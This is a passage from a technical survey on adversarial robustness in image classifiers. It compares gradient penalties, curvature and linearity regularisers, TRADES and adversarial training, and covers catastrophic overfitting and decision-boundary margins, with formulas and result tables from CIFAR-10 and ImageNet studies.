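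Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, avoid the extra pass by measuring the slope directly. They move the input a short distance h in the attack direction d and compute

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*\;\approx\;\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}$$

with h = 0.001. If h equals ε and the penalty has weight ε, the clean loss cancels and what remains is L(x + εd), the loss in one-step adversarial training. The gradient penalty and one-step training therefore differ only in how far from the data they measure the slope.

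### How closely the two methods match

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation by training many copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They trained some with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalty, some on clean images mixed with one-step ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, and some with seven-step PGD. They varied ε for each method, then attacked every network with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255.

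To compare norms, they multiplied each ℓ∞ budget by √3,072, about 55, which gives the ℓ2 length of a change that moves all 3,072 values by the full budget. On this scale, gradient penalties and adversarial training with the matching attacks gave nearly identical curves for gradient size, vulnerability and clean accuracy. Networks with the same average gradient were about equally vulnerable, whichever method trained them. The trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability was also about the same for all of these methods, including PGD.

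The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms for the penalty made almost no difference. In linear models this choice matters a good deal, since an ℓ1 penalty can remove features altogether. In deep networks, the two penalties probably have similar effects because the entries of the input gradient behave like unrelated random numbers of similar size, so both norms rise and fall together.

This is good evidence for small budgets, but 0.5% of the pixel range is only about a sixth of the usual 8/255. Even at a much smaller budget, the gradient at the data underestimates how much the loss will rise, though it still predicts which networks are more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, with attacks of 0.08% of the pixel range, the slope at an image was on average only half the slope in its surroundings. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this may be why PGD works better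 in practice than a single step.

They used the enlarged images mainly to study the effect of input size. Standard initialisation gives the weights on d inputs a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the output on the same scale whatever d is. An ℓ∞ attack adds up d effects of that size, so its total effect grows like √d. The team proved that this holds at initialisation for a broad class of networks, and they observed the same growth after training. Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies √d by eight. They enlarged the images by copying pixels, which adds no information, and clean accuracy did not change, so the extra vulnerability must come from the network rather than the data. PGD training removed the dependence on size when the perturbation budget was large enough, at about the point where clean accuracy started to fall.

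The penalty acts on gradients at the training images, and its effect carries over only partly to new images. Without strong regularisation, gradients on test images grew after about 50 passes through the data, while those on training images kept shrinking. Test accuracy was still improving at that stage, so the last gains in clean accuracy came as the network became more vulnerable.

### Average slope and steepest slope

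Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, connected one-step adversarial training with total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall. Image-processing researchers use a total-variation penalty to remove noise from pictures, because it flattens small fluctuations but still allows sharp edges. A classifier needs something similar: little change around the data and a quick change between classes. Finlay and colleagues added a penalty on the steepest slope as well, so that the full objective is

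$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(x)]\;+\;\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*\;+\;\lambda\max_x\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

The middle term is the total-variation penalty, which one-step adversarial training adds to first order in ε. The last term penalises the Lipschitz constant. In practice, this constant is estimated by the steepest slope found in each batch of training images, which can be much lower than the steepest slope over the whole input space.

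They trained a 34-layer ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 with altered images only 0.01 away from the originals in ℓ2, then attacked it with PGD. The table gives error rates in per cent and the median distance, which is the ℓ2 budget at which half the test images are misclassified.

| Training | Clean error | Median distance | Error at ℓ2 0.1 | Error at ℓ2 1.5 | Error at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.07 | 0.09 | 53.98 | 100 | 100 |
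| ℓ2 Lipschitz penalty only | 4.28 | 0.21 | 19.13 | 100 | 99.96 |
| One-step FGSM | 3.87 | 0.19 | 23.26 | 100 | 92.74 |
| One-step ℓ2 attack | 3.58 | 0.30 | 13.54 | 99.92 | 98.34 |
| One-step ℓ2 attack and Lipschitz penalty | 4.13 | 0.31 | 12.52 | 99.89 | 98.10 |

One-step ℓ2 training more than tripled the median distance, and clean error fell slightly. It also cut the largest loss gradient on the test images from 85 to 32. At the larger budgets the gain almost disappeared, which is unsurprising because these budgets allow changes at least 150 times as long as those used in training. The result applies to a very small training budget and leaves open what a larger one would have done.

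### Why random noise is a weak substitute

Adding random noise to training images is an older and cheaper way to make a network less sensitive to its input. Suppose the noise is independent for each input value, with mean zero and variance σ². The gradient term then averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, and the next term in the expansion takes over:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_j^2}$$

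Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, pointed out that this sum of second derivatives has no lower bound, so minimising it directly can cause problems. He showed that for network training the sum reduces to a non-negative penalty containing only first derivatives. With squared error and a single output f, the penalty is the average of σ²‖∇f(x)‖₂². This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, the family that includes ridge regression. If f is linear, its gradient is the weight vector and the penalty is the ridge penalty.

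The noise penalty is proportional to σ², whereas the adversarial penalty is proportional to ε. If σ and ε both shrink by a factor of 10, the noise penalty falls by a factor of 100 and the adversarial penalty by a factor of 10. A single draw of noise also typically changes the loss less than an attack of the same size. If each input value moves up or down by ε at random, the loss typically changes by about ε times the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, while an attacker who moves each value by ε can raise it by about ε times the ℓ1 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 derivatives are equal in magnitude, the attacker's effect is about 55 times as large.

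Goodfellow and colleagues ran a control experiment with maxout networks on MNIST digits. They trained one network on images with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random ±ε on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% |

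All three altered training sets had the same limit on the size of the changes, so the gain came from the direction of the changes. The 17.9% figure probably overstates robustness, since training and testing used the same one-step attack, but the comparison with noise doesn't depend on its exact value. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search among noisy versions of an image for the ones that are hardest to classify correctly.

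### From one gradient to the whole Jacobian

The loss gradient combines the slopes of all the class scores into one vector. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss and the extension of logistic loss to many classes, it is

$$\nabla_x L = J(x)^{\top}(p-y)$$

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input values. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The vector p holds the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. As Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi note, a penalty on the loss gradient therefore limits the sensitivity of the network's scores only in the direction p − y. The scores may still be very sensitive in another direction, and an attack with several steps can find it.

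The operator norm of the Jacobian covers every direction. It is the most that an input change of size 1 in ℓp can change the scores, measured in ℓq:

$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q$$

With one score, J has a single row, and the operator norm is the dual norm of that row. When p and q are both 2, the operator norm is the largest singular value of J. The singular values are the factors by which J stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions.

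The power method finds the direction that J stretches most. It starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. For example, J might be a 2-by-2 matrix that stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. If v starts at (0.1, 0.995), almost entirely in the wrong direction, the first round gives (0.67, 0.74) and the second gives (0.99, 0.12). The stretch along v rises from 1.04 to 2.15 and then to 2.98, close to the true maximum of 3.

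PGD makes the same kind of passes through a network. A forward pass computes the scores, the attack's loss determines which change in the scores is most useful, and a backward pass multiplies that change by the transpose of the Jacobian to get a direction in input space. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that under certain conditions the two procedures are identical, and that adversarial training then minimises

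$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[L(x)+\lambda\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}\big]$$

where λ is the weight of the attack term.

Their theorem applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear for each pattern of active and inactive units, so it divides the input space into regions where the Jacobian is constant. The theorem requires all inputs within the budget around x to lie in one region. The attack must also maximise the ℓq distance between the clean and the attacked scores, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or ∞, and its step size must tend to infinity. In that limit, projection discards the previous position and places the new point at distance ε from x in the latest direction, just as the power method keeps only its latest vector.

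Standard PGD training violates all three conditions: its steps are small, its attack maximises cross-entropy, and its budget usually spans many regions. The theorem also equates two procedures that don't necessarily find the true maximum. For example, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard for an ℓ∞ input change and ℓ2 distance between scores. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the theorem describes ordinary practice.

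### Evidence from CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues compared PGD training with a direct penalty on the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training image. They used a seven-layer convolutional network and an ℓ2 budget of 1.75, and tuned the penalties so that clean accuracy was roughly the same.

| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 83.6% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian at the data | 84.6% |
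| Global penalty on the weight matrices | 81.5% |

Under ten-step PGD attacks, the PGD-trained and Jacobian-penalised networks were equally accurate across the range of attack budgets. The result was the same for a larger network, where the two methods had clean accuracies of 91.8% and 91.3%. Both methods also greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, which the team measured up to the last hidden layer on 200 test images. The attacks lined up closely with the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, as the theory predicts.

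The global penalty in the table acts on the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. The product of these values bounds the network's slope everywhere. The penalty had almost no effect on the Jacobian's singular values and gave little robustness, although it lowered clean accuracy the most. In a deep network this bound can be far too loose to be useful. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi calculated similar bounds between 10¹² and 10²³ for their networks, but the steepest slopes they measured on test images were no more than about 14. Much of a global penalty's effect also falls on the steep transitions between classes, where a good classifier has to change quickly.

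Roth and colleagues tested where PGD training acts by adding noise to test images and counting the ReLU units that kept their state. More units kept their state after PGD training or with the Jacobian penalty, which means that the linear regions around the data had grown. Neither method had any effect around points drawn at random from the input space, so adversarial training smooths the function only near the data.

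They also measured how far each network's output departs from a straight-line prediction as the input moves. For the PGD-trained network and the one with the Jacobian penalty, the departure stayed small up to the training budget, even in adversarial directions, whereas the ordinary network's output curved away much sooner. The Jacobian can therefore stay nearly constant across many regions, and the theorem's conclusion can hold approximately at budgets that violate its strict condition. However, the measurements come from finished networks, and training produced much of the linearity, so they are weaker evidence about early training, when the output may still curve sharply within the budget.

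### What a gradient penalty misses

Roth and colleagues argue that a penalty on the loss gradient cannot protect well against multi-step attacks, because one backward pass is like one round of the power method and often misses the direction in which the network stretches a perturbation most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found gradient penalties about as good as PGD training. Part of the disagreement is probably due to different perturbation sizes, since the slope of the loss can change much less within 1.3/255 than within 8/255.

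*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, a type of image classifier, on clean ImageNet photographs with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the model classified 51.58% of images correctly at ε = 4/255, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, and training took 60% of the computation of adversarial training with three-step PGD. At this ε, penalising the slope at the clean images therefore achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of the best adversarial training, more than the power-method argument would suggest.

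A small gradient can also be misleading. Finlay, Calder and colleagues estimate the distance from an image to an error by dividing the rise in loss needed to cause the error by the size of the gradient. In the logistic regression example, an error requires the loss to rise from 0.127 to 0.693, and the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 0.48, so the estimate is 1.2 in ℓ∞, while the true distance is 0.5. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't move the decision boundary, but it makes the model so confident that the gradient almost vanishes and the estimate rises to more than eight million. The estimate may still be useful for ranking images within one network, as the team proposed, but it is not a safe way to compare networks.

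A network has masked gradients when its gradients are small or uninformative even though a small change to the input would fool it. An attack that follows the gradient fails on such a network, so the network looks more robust than it is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that attackers have broken many defences that mask gradients by replacing the part that hides the gradient with a differentiable approximation.

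Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi's results may include a case of gradient masking. They added a layer that uses the tanh function to limit the range of the scores. Without adversarial training, this layer cut the error under PGD at 8/255 from 100% to 73.3%. Tanh flattens the gradient wherever the scores are large, so PGD may have had less gradient to follow. They also tried the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class and no gradient, and PGD remained stronger. That counts against masking, though they ran the Boundary attack for only 5,000 iterations on 1,000 images.

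Masking can also arise during training. A gradient penalty at x limits the slope of the loss only at x, so the loss can be flat there and rise steeply a short distance away. One-step adversarial training has a similar weakness, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with ImageNet networks. As the perturbation budget grows, the outcome depends more on how quickly the gradient changes between the image and the edge of the allowed region.

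## Curvature and consistency of predictions around each input

A small input gradient at a training image gives little protection if the gradient grows quickly nearby. Curvature is how fast this gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values, describes curvature fully, and each of its eigenvalues is the curvature along one of a set of perpendicular directions.

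### How curvature brings errors closer

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how near an error can be. For a correctly classified input, let c be the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, g the ℓ2 length of the input gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If a quadratic describes the loss well near the input, a change of length r raises the loss by at most gr + νr²/2. The prediction can't change until the rise reaches c, so the distance to the nearest error is at least

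$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

When g = 1 and c = 1, the distance given by the formula approaches c/g = 1 as the curvature ν approaches 0. The distance falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and to 0.33 at ν = 12.

Under the same formula, a gradient penalty alone has a limited effect. If the curvature stays at 12 and the gradient shrinks from 1 to 0, the distance rises only from 0.33 to 0.41. Removing the curvature and leaving the gradient at 1 triples the original distance.

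Replacing g with the gradient's component along the direction of greatest curvature gives an upper bound on the distance. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. With a curvature of 4, cosines of 0.43 and 0.90 give upper bounds of 0.61 and 0.52, so the lower bound of 0.5 is close to the true distance wherever the quadratic approximation is reasonably accurate.

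A ReLU network needs some care here, because its scores are linear within each region and their second derivatives are zero there. The curvature that matters comes from the gradient jumping as the input crosses from one region to the next. The team therefore estimated curvature along a direction z from the change in gradient over a finite distance h:

$$Hz\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

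### Curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on DeepFool examples. They then averaged the Hessian's eigenvalues over 100 test images. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shrank those sharply. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255.

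| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before fine-tuning, a twenty-step attack lowered accuracy far more than a one-step attack. After fine-tuning, the difference was about four percentage points, because the gradient hardly changed within the perturbation budget, so one step reached nearly the same point as twenty. This agrees with Roth and colleagues' finding that PGD-trained networks stay almost linear up to the training budget.

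### A curvature penalty on its own

The drop in curvature might have been a side effect of some other change that made the network robust. To find out, the team trained networks with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds a multiple of

$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2$$

to the clean loss, where z points along the FGSM step and has length 1. An FGSM step usually points in a direction of high curvature, so checking it alone is much cheaper than checking every direction. The altered image contributes only its gradient, and training never rewards the network for classifying it correctly. The robust accuracies below are for 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

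| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, Wide ResNet | Robust, ResNet-18 | Robust, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

On the ResNet-18, CURE reached 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Low curvature is therefore enough to produce most of the robustness that adversarial training gives. CURE also reduced clean accuracy almost as much, by 13.7 percentage points compared with 15.5 for adversarial training.

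The remaining gap of 7.4 points means that something other than curvature contributes, or that CURE controls curvature imperfectly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that higher-order effects, or poorly chosen values of h and the penalty strength, could explain it. CURE also compares the gradient at each input with the gradient at only one nearby point, whereas PGD searches the whole allowed region, so the loss may still curve elsewhere in that region.

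CURE kept most of its robustness under stronger attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which counts an image as misclassified if any of four attacks succeeds. It lowered CURE's robust accuracy figures from 36.3% to 33.7% and from 41.4% to 38.5%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost about as much, falling from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. Defences that had merely masked their gradients often lost more than 20 points.

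Lower curvature also reduces overfitting, though it does not always improve robust accuracy on new images. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) changed only the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 ended with a robust accuracy of 82.5% on its CIFAR-10 training images and 49.3% on test images. With SiLU, a smooth function with low curvature, the figures were 56.2% and 48.9%. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 33 points to 7, almost entirely because the network fitted the training images less closely. On CIFAR-100, however, SiLU improved the final robust accuracy on test images from 18.8% to 24.3%.

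### Penalising departures from a straight line

Curvature at a point predicts the loss well only as far as the quadratic holds. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured instead the largest error of the straight-line prediction anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

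In the logistic regression example from the previous section, the true rise in loss was 0.057 and the straight-line estimate 0.048, so γ is 0.009. By the definition of γ, every allowed change satisfies

$$L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L(x)+|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

Lowering all three terms on the right therefore lowers the worst-case loss, without assuming that the loss is quadratic. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) does this directly. At each update, it uses a few gradient steps to search for the input change δ at which the loss differs most from its linear approximation. Training then minimises the clean loss plus λ times that difference plus μ times |δ·∇L(x)|, where λ and μ are chosen weights.

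LLR's main attraction is speed. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, it needed two search steps per update, while the adversarial training baseline used 30. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. On 1,000 test images, LLR had a clean accuracy of 72.7% and a robust accuracy of 47.0%, against 69.2% and 39.7% for the baseline. At ε = 16/255, however, both methods had a robust accuracy of about 6%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

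Qin and colleagues also retrained several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same wide network, a smooth activation function and the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Their strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn and counts as successful if any attempt works.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
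| LLR | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training lost five points between the two attacks and LLR only two, which suggests that some masking remains in ordinary adversarial training. Among the original teams' published networks, CURE scored seven points below adversarial training under the strongest attack. After both were retrained in a common set-up, the gap was 3.4 points, so part of the original gap probably came from training settings.

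LLR's best CIFAR-10 result, from a deeper network, was 52.81%. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% for this model with AutoAttack. It was the only one of the 49 deterministic models they tested whose result did not fall below the reported figure.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Qin and colleagues measured γ during adversarial training with different numbers of PGD steps. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy reached about 46%, but with one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was zero. LLR still reached 44.5% robust accuracy with two search steps and the gradient term switched off.

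Researchers call such failures catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists the one-step attack used in training but loses nearly all its resistance to PGD, often within a single epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports an example with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

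FGSM finds the exact worst case of a linear loss, so the collapse can happen only if the loss stops being linear within the perturbation budget. The team tracked linearity with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

The effect does not require depth, since it also occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters. One of these filters had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the team could not find individual filters that caused the effect.

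A common remedy is to start FGSM from a random point. This raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. The randomness itself mattered little. A random start helps because it makes the average change to the input smaller, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. At ε = 8/255, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Both figures come from runs stopped early, before any collapse.

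The team's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment. Unlike CURE, it depends only on the gradient's direction, not its size. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse even at 32/255, but it took about three times as long as FGSM alone.

### What happens during a collapse

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with steps of different lengths along the FGSM direction. The network did well against steps of 6/255 but badly against steps of 2/255. The researchers call this epsilon overfitting, in which training lowers the loss at the fixed distance used by the training attack but leaves a ridge of high loss between the input and that distance.

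Their warning signal is the cosine between two gradients that one-step training already computes, one at the attack's starting point and one at the altered image. For short steps, how far the cosine falls below 1 depends on how much curvature changes the gradient's direction. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to drop about 50 batches before there was a visible gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD.

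SORA uses a related measure to shorten the attack's step when the gradient changes quickly. On CIFAR-10, it almost always kept the longest step. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it adjusted the step throughout training and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while plain FGSM training and two newer one-step methods stayed below 2%.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the weights during catastrophic overfitting. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but robustness fell by about three quarters. One-step training therefore has almost no gradient to push the weights back.

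To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Pan applied this to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the scores for clean and altered images. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, against 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights. Without the reset, half the runs collapsed. Four runs is a small sample, and the reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights.

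Among the earlier remedies in Pan's comparison, GradAlign reached 48.0% and LIET, a 2025 method based on eliminating label information, reached 50.0%. ELLE, another penalty on departures from linearity, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points, probably because at least one run collapsed despite the penalty.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network predict a particular class. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, and that the network learns to predict the label from that pattern. Rivas and Frank's frozen linear attack probably leaked labels in a similar way.

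To test this, the team added a training term based on the distance between each perturbation and the average perturbation for its class. At ε = 16/255, ordinary one-step training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 34% when the term was added. This supports the idea that class patterns contribute to the failure, but the term also changes the perturbations, so it could have helped for other reasons.

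These accounts are compatible. A network that predicts the label from the FGSM pattern has a low loss at the FGSM point and a higher loss elsewhere, so the loss must be non-linear. Pan's measurements explain why training does not correct this. It is less clear what starts the collapse.

### TRADES: a penalty on changes in the prediction

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed, penalises any change in the network's prediction within the budget. They derived it by splitting robust error into ordinary mistakes and correct predictions that lie too close to the boundary. Write p(x) for the predicted probabilities at x. In the usual version, TRADES minimises the average of

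$$L(x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_k p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}$$

The sum over the classes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. (Zhang and colleagues' formula uses 1/λ in place of β and cross-entropy in place of the divergence, which leads to the same worst δ.) A larger β gives a smoother function and trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

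The min-max loss of ordinary adversarial training splits in the same way:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)=L(x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \log\frac{p_y(x)}{p_y(x+\delta)}$$

The min-max and TRADES losses have the same first term. The second term of the min-max loss involves only the true class y and has a fixed weight of 1. TRADES sums the same logarithm over all classes, weighting each by its clean predicted probability, and multiplies the sum by β. Because TRADES uses the label only in the clean loss, it can also apply its penalty to unlabelled images.

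As a numerical example, we can compare a correctly classified input with a misclassified one in logistic regression, assuming as before that an attack can shift the output margin by 0.4.

| | Margin 2 (correct) | Margin −2 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss, in both methods | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Second term, min-max loss | 0.057 | 0.360 |
| Second term, TRADES with β = 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Second term, TRADES with β = 6 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

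For the correctly classified input, TRADES with β = 6, which Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, happens to give almost the same penalty as the min-max loss. For the misclassified input, the min-max penalty is more than six times as large, because the attack makes a bad prediction worse. TRADES penalises only changes in the prediction and relies on the clean loss to correct the mistake. The alteration that maximises its penalty moves this input towards the right class, because that changes the prediction most.

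The divergence of 0.009 equals the value of γ found earlier because, when the scores are linear in the input, the divergence is the error of the straight-line prediction of the loss. In that case, TRADES and LLR penalise the same quantity. In a deep network, they differ to the extent that the scores are nonlinear in the input. The min-max penalty also contains the slope term, which is 0.048 in this example. The slope term shrinks in proportion to ε and the divergence roughly in proportion to ε², so a smaller ε requires a larger β for the same effect.

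Zhang and colleagues also add a little random noise to the clean image before the attack's first step. Without the noise, PGD would start at δ = 0, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attack would never leave the clean image.

Under AutoAttack, the published TRADES network for CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 53.1%, down from a reported 56.4%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.0%. Much of this lead comes from other differences in training. When Qin and colleagues trained both methods in the same set-up, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 49.5% under their strongest attack and adversarial training had 48.8%, with clean accuracies of 87.4% and 85.1%. Between a weaker attack and the strongest one, TRADES lost only one point while adversarial training lost five, as one would expect if TRADES leaves a smoother loss around each image.

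## Distance from inputs to the decision boundary

The input margin depends on how far apart the class scores are and on how quickly they change as the input moves. Adversarial training can affect both, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Two ways to lengthen the distance

Because a global Lipschitz constant makes the first section's bound on the input margin too loose for deep networks, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, use a local version that they credit to Hein and Andriushchenko. Let y be the predicted class, let f_y and f_k be the scores of classes y and k, and let L_k be the Lipschitz constant of f_y − f_k within a distance r of the input x. Then

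$$\text{input margin}\;\ge\;\min\Big\{\,r,\ \min_{k\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_k(x)}{L_k}\Big\}$$

The gap between the two scores, f_y − f_k, shrinks by at most L_k per unit of distance, so the input must move at least (f_y − f_k)/L_k before the gap closes. This guarantee holds only up to distance r, because L_k bounds the slope only within that distance. The nearest boundary may be with a class other than the runner-up. For example, a gap of 2 to the runner-up with a slope of 4 can close after a distance of 0.5, while a gap of 3 to another class with a slope of 10 can close after 0.3.

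The linear score 3x₁ − 4x₂ from the first section gives the input (1, 0.5) an output margin of 1. The score's ℓ2 slope is 5, so the input margin is 0.2. Changing the weights to (4, −3) leaves the slope at 5 but raises the output margin to 2.5, so the input margin grows to 0.5. Changing the original weights to (1.5, −1) instead leaves the output margin at 1 but lowers the slope to about 1.8, so the input margin grows to about 0.55. Both changes also rotate the boundary, so other inputs may end up closer to it.

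A classifier can become less confident and more robust at the same time. If the output margin halves while the slope falls to a quarter of its former value, the guaranteed distance to the decision boundary doubles.

### Where plain gradient descent ends up

Suppose a linear classifier without an intercept can separate the training data, and let γ be the largest ℓ2 distance it can keep between its decision boundary and the nearest training input. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on ordinary logistic regression turns the weight vector towards the maximum-margin direction, which achieves γ. Researchers call this an implicit bias because no term in the objective rewards distance.

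The direction of the weight vector converges very slowly. Once every example is correctly classified, the loss falls exponentially as the output margins grow, so the gradients almost vanish and the vector's length grows only like log T after T steps. The part pointing in wrong directions stays bounded but does not disappear. The error in direction therefore shrinks like 1/log T, and halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

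Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, use a single training input, (1, 0), in the positive class to illustrate how slowly training can increase the distance to the boundary. The best boundary is the vertical line through the origin, at a distance of 1 from the input. Suppose training starts from the weights (0, 10) with a step size of 1. The second input value is zero, so the gradient never changes the second weight, and the boundary approaches the best one only as the first weight grows. The first weight must reach 20.6 for the boundary to be 0.9 away, which takes about 900 million steps because that weight grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

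Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.9 finds the right direction in 13 steps. Its loss contains ε times the length of the weight vector, so its gradient directly shrinks the useless second weight. The starting point was deliberately bad, and from zero weights both methods would find the right direction in one step.

### What adversarial training changes in the linear case

Charles and colleagues proved a general version for logistic regression with ℓ2 attacks when ε is smaller than γ. Gradient descent on adversarial examples moves the boundary at least ε away from every training input, in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). They first showed that the average worst-case loss falls at a rate of (log t)²/t, where t is the number of steps. Once this average drops below (log 2)/n, where n is the number of examples, every example has a worst-case loss below log 2. A score of zero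 gives a loss of log 2, so every example stays on the right side of the boundary under attack.

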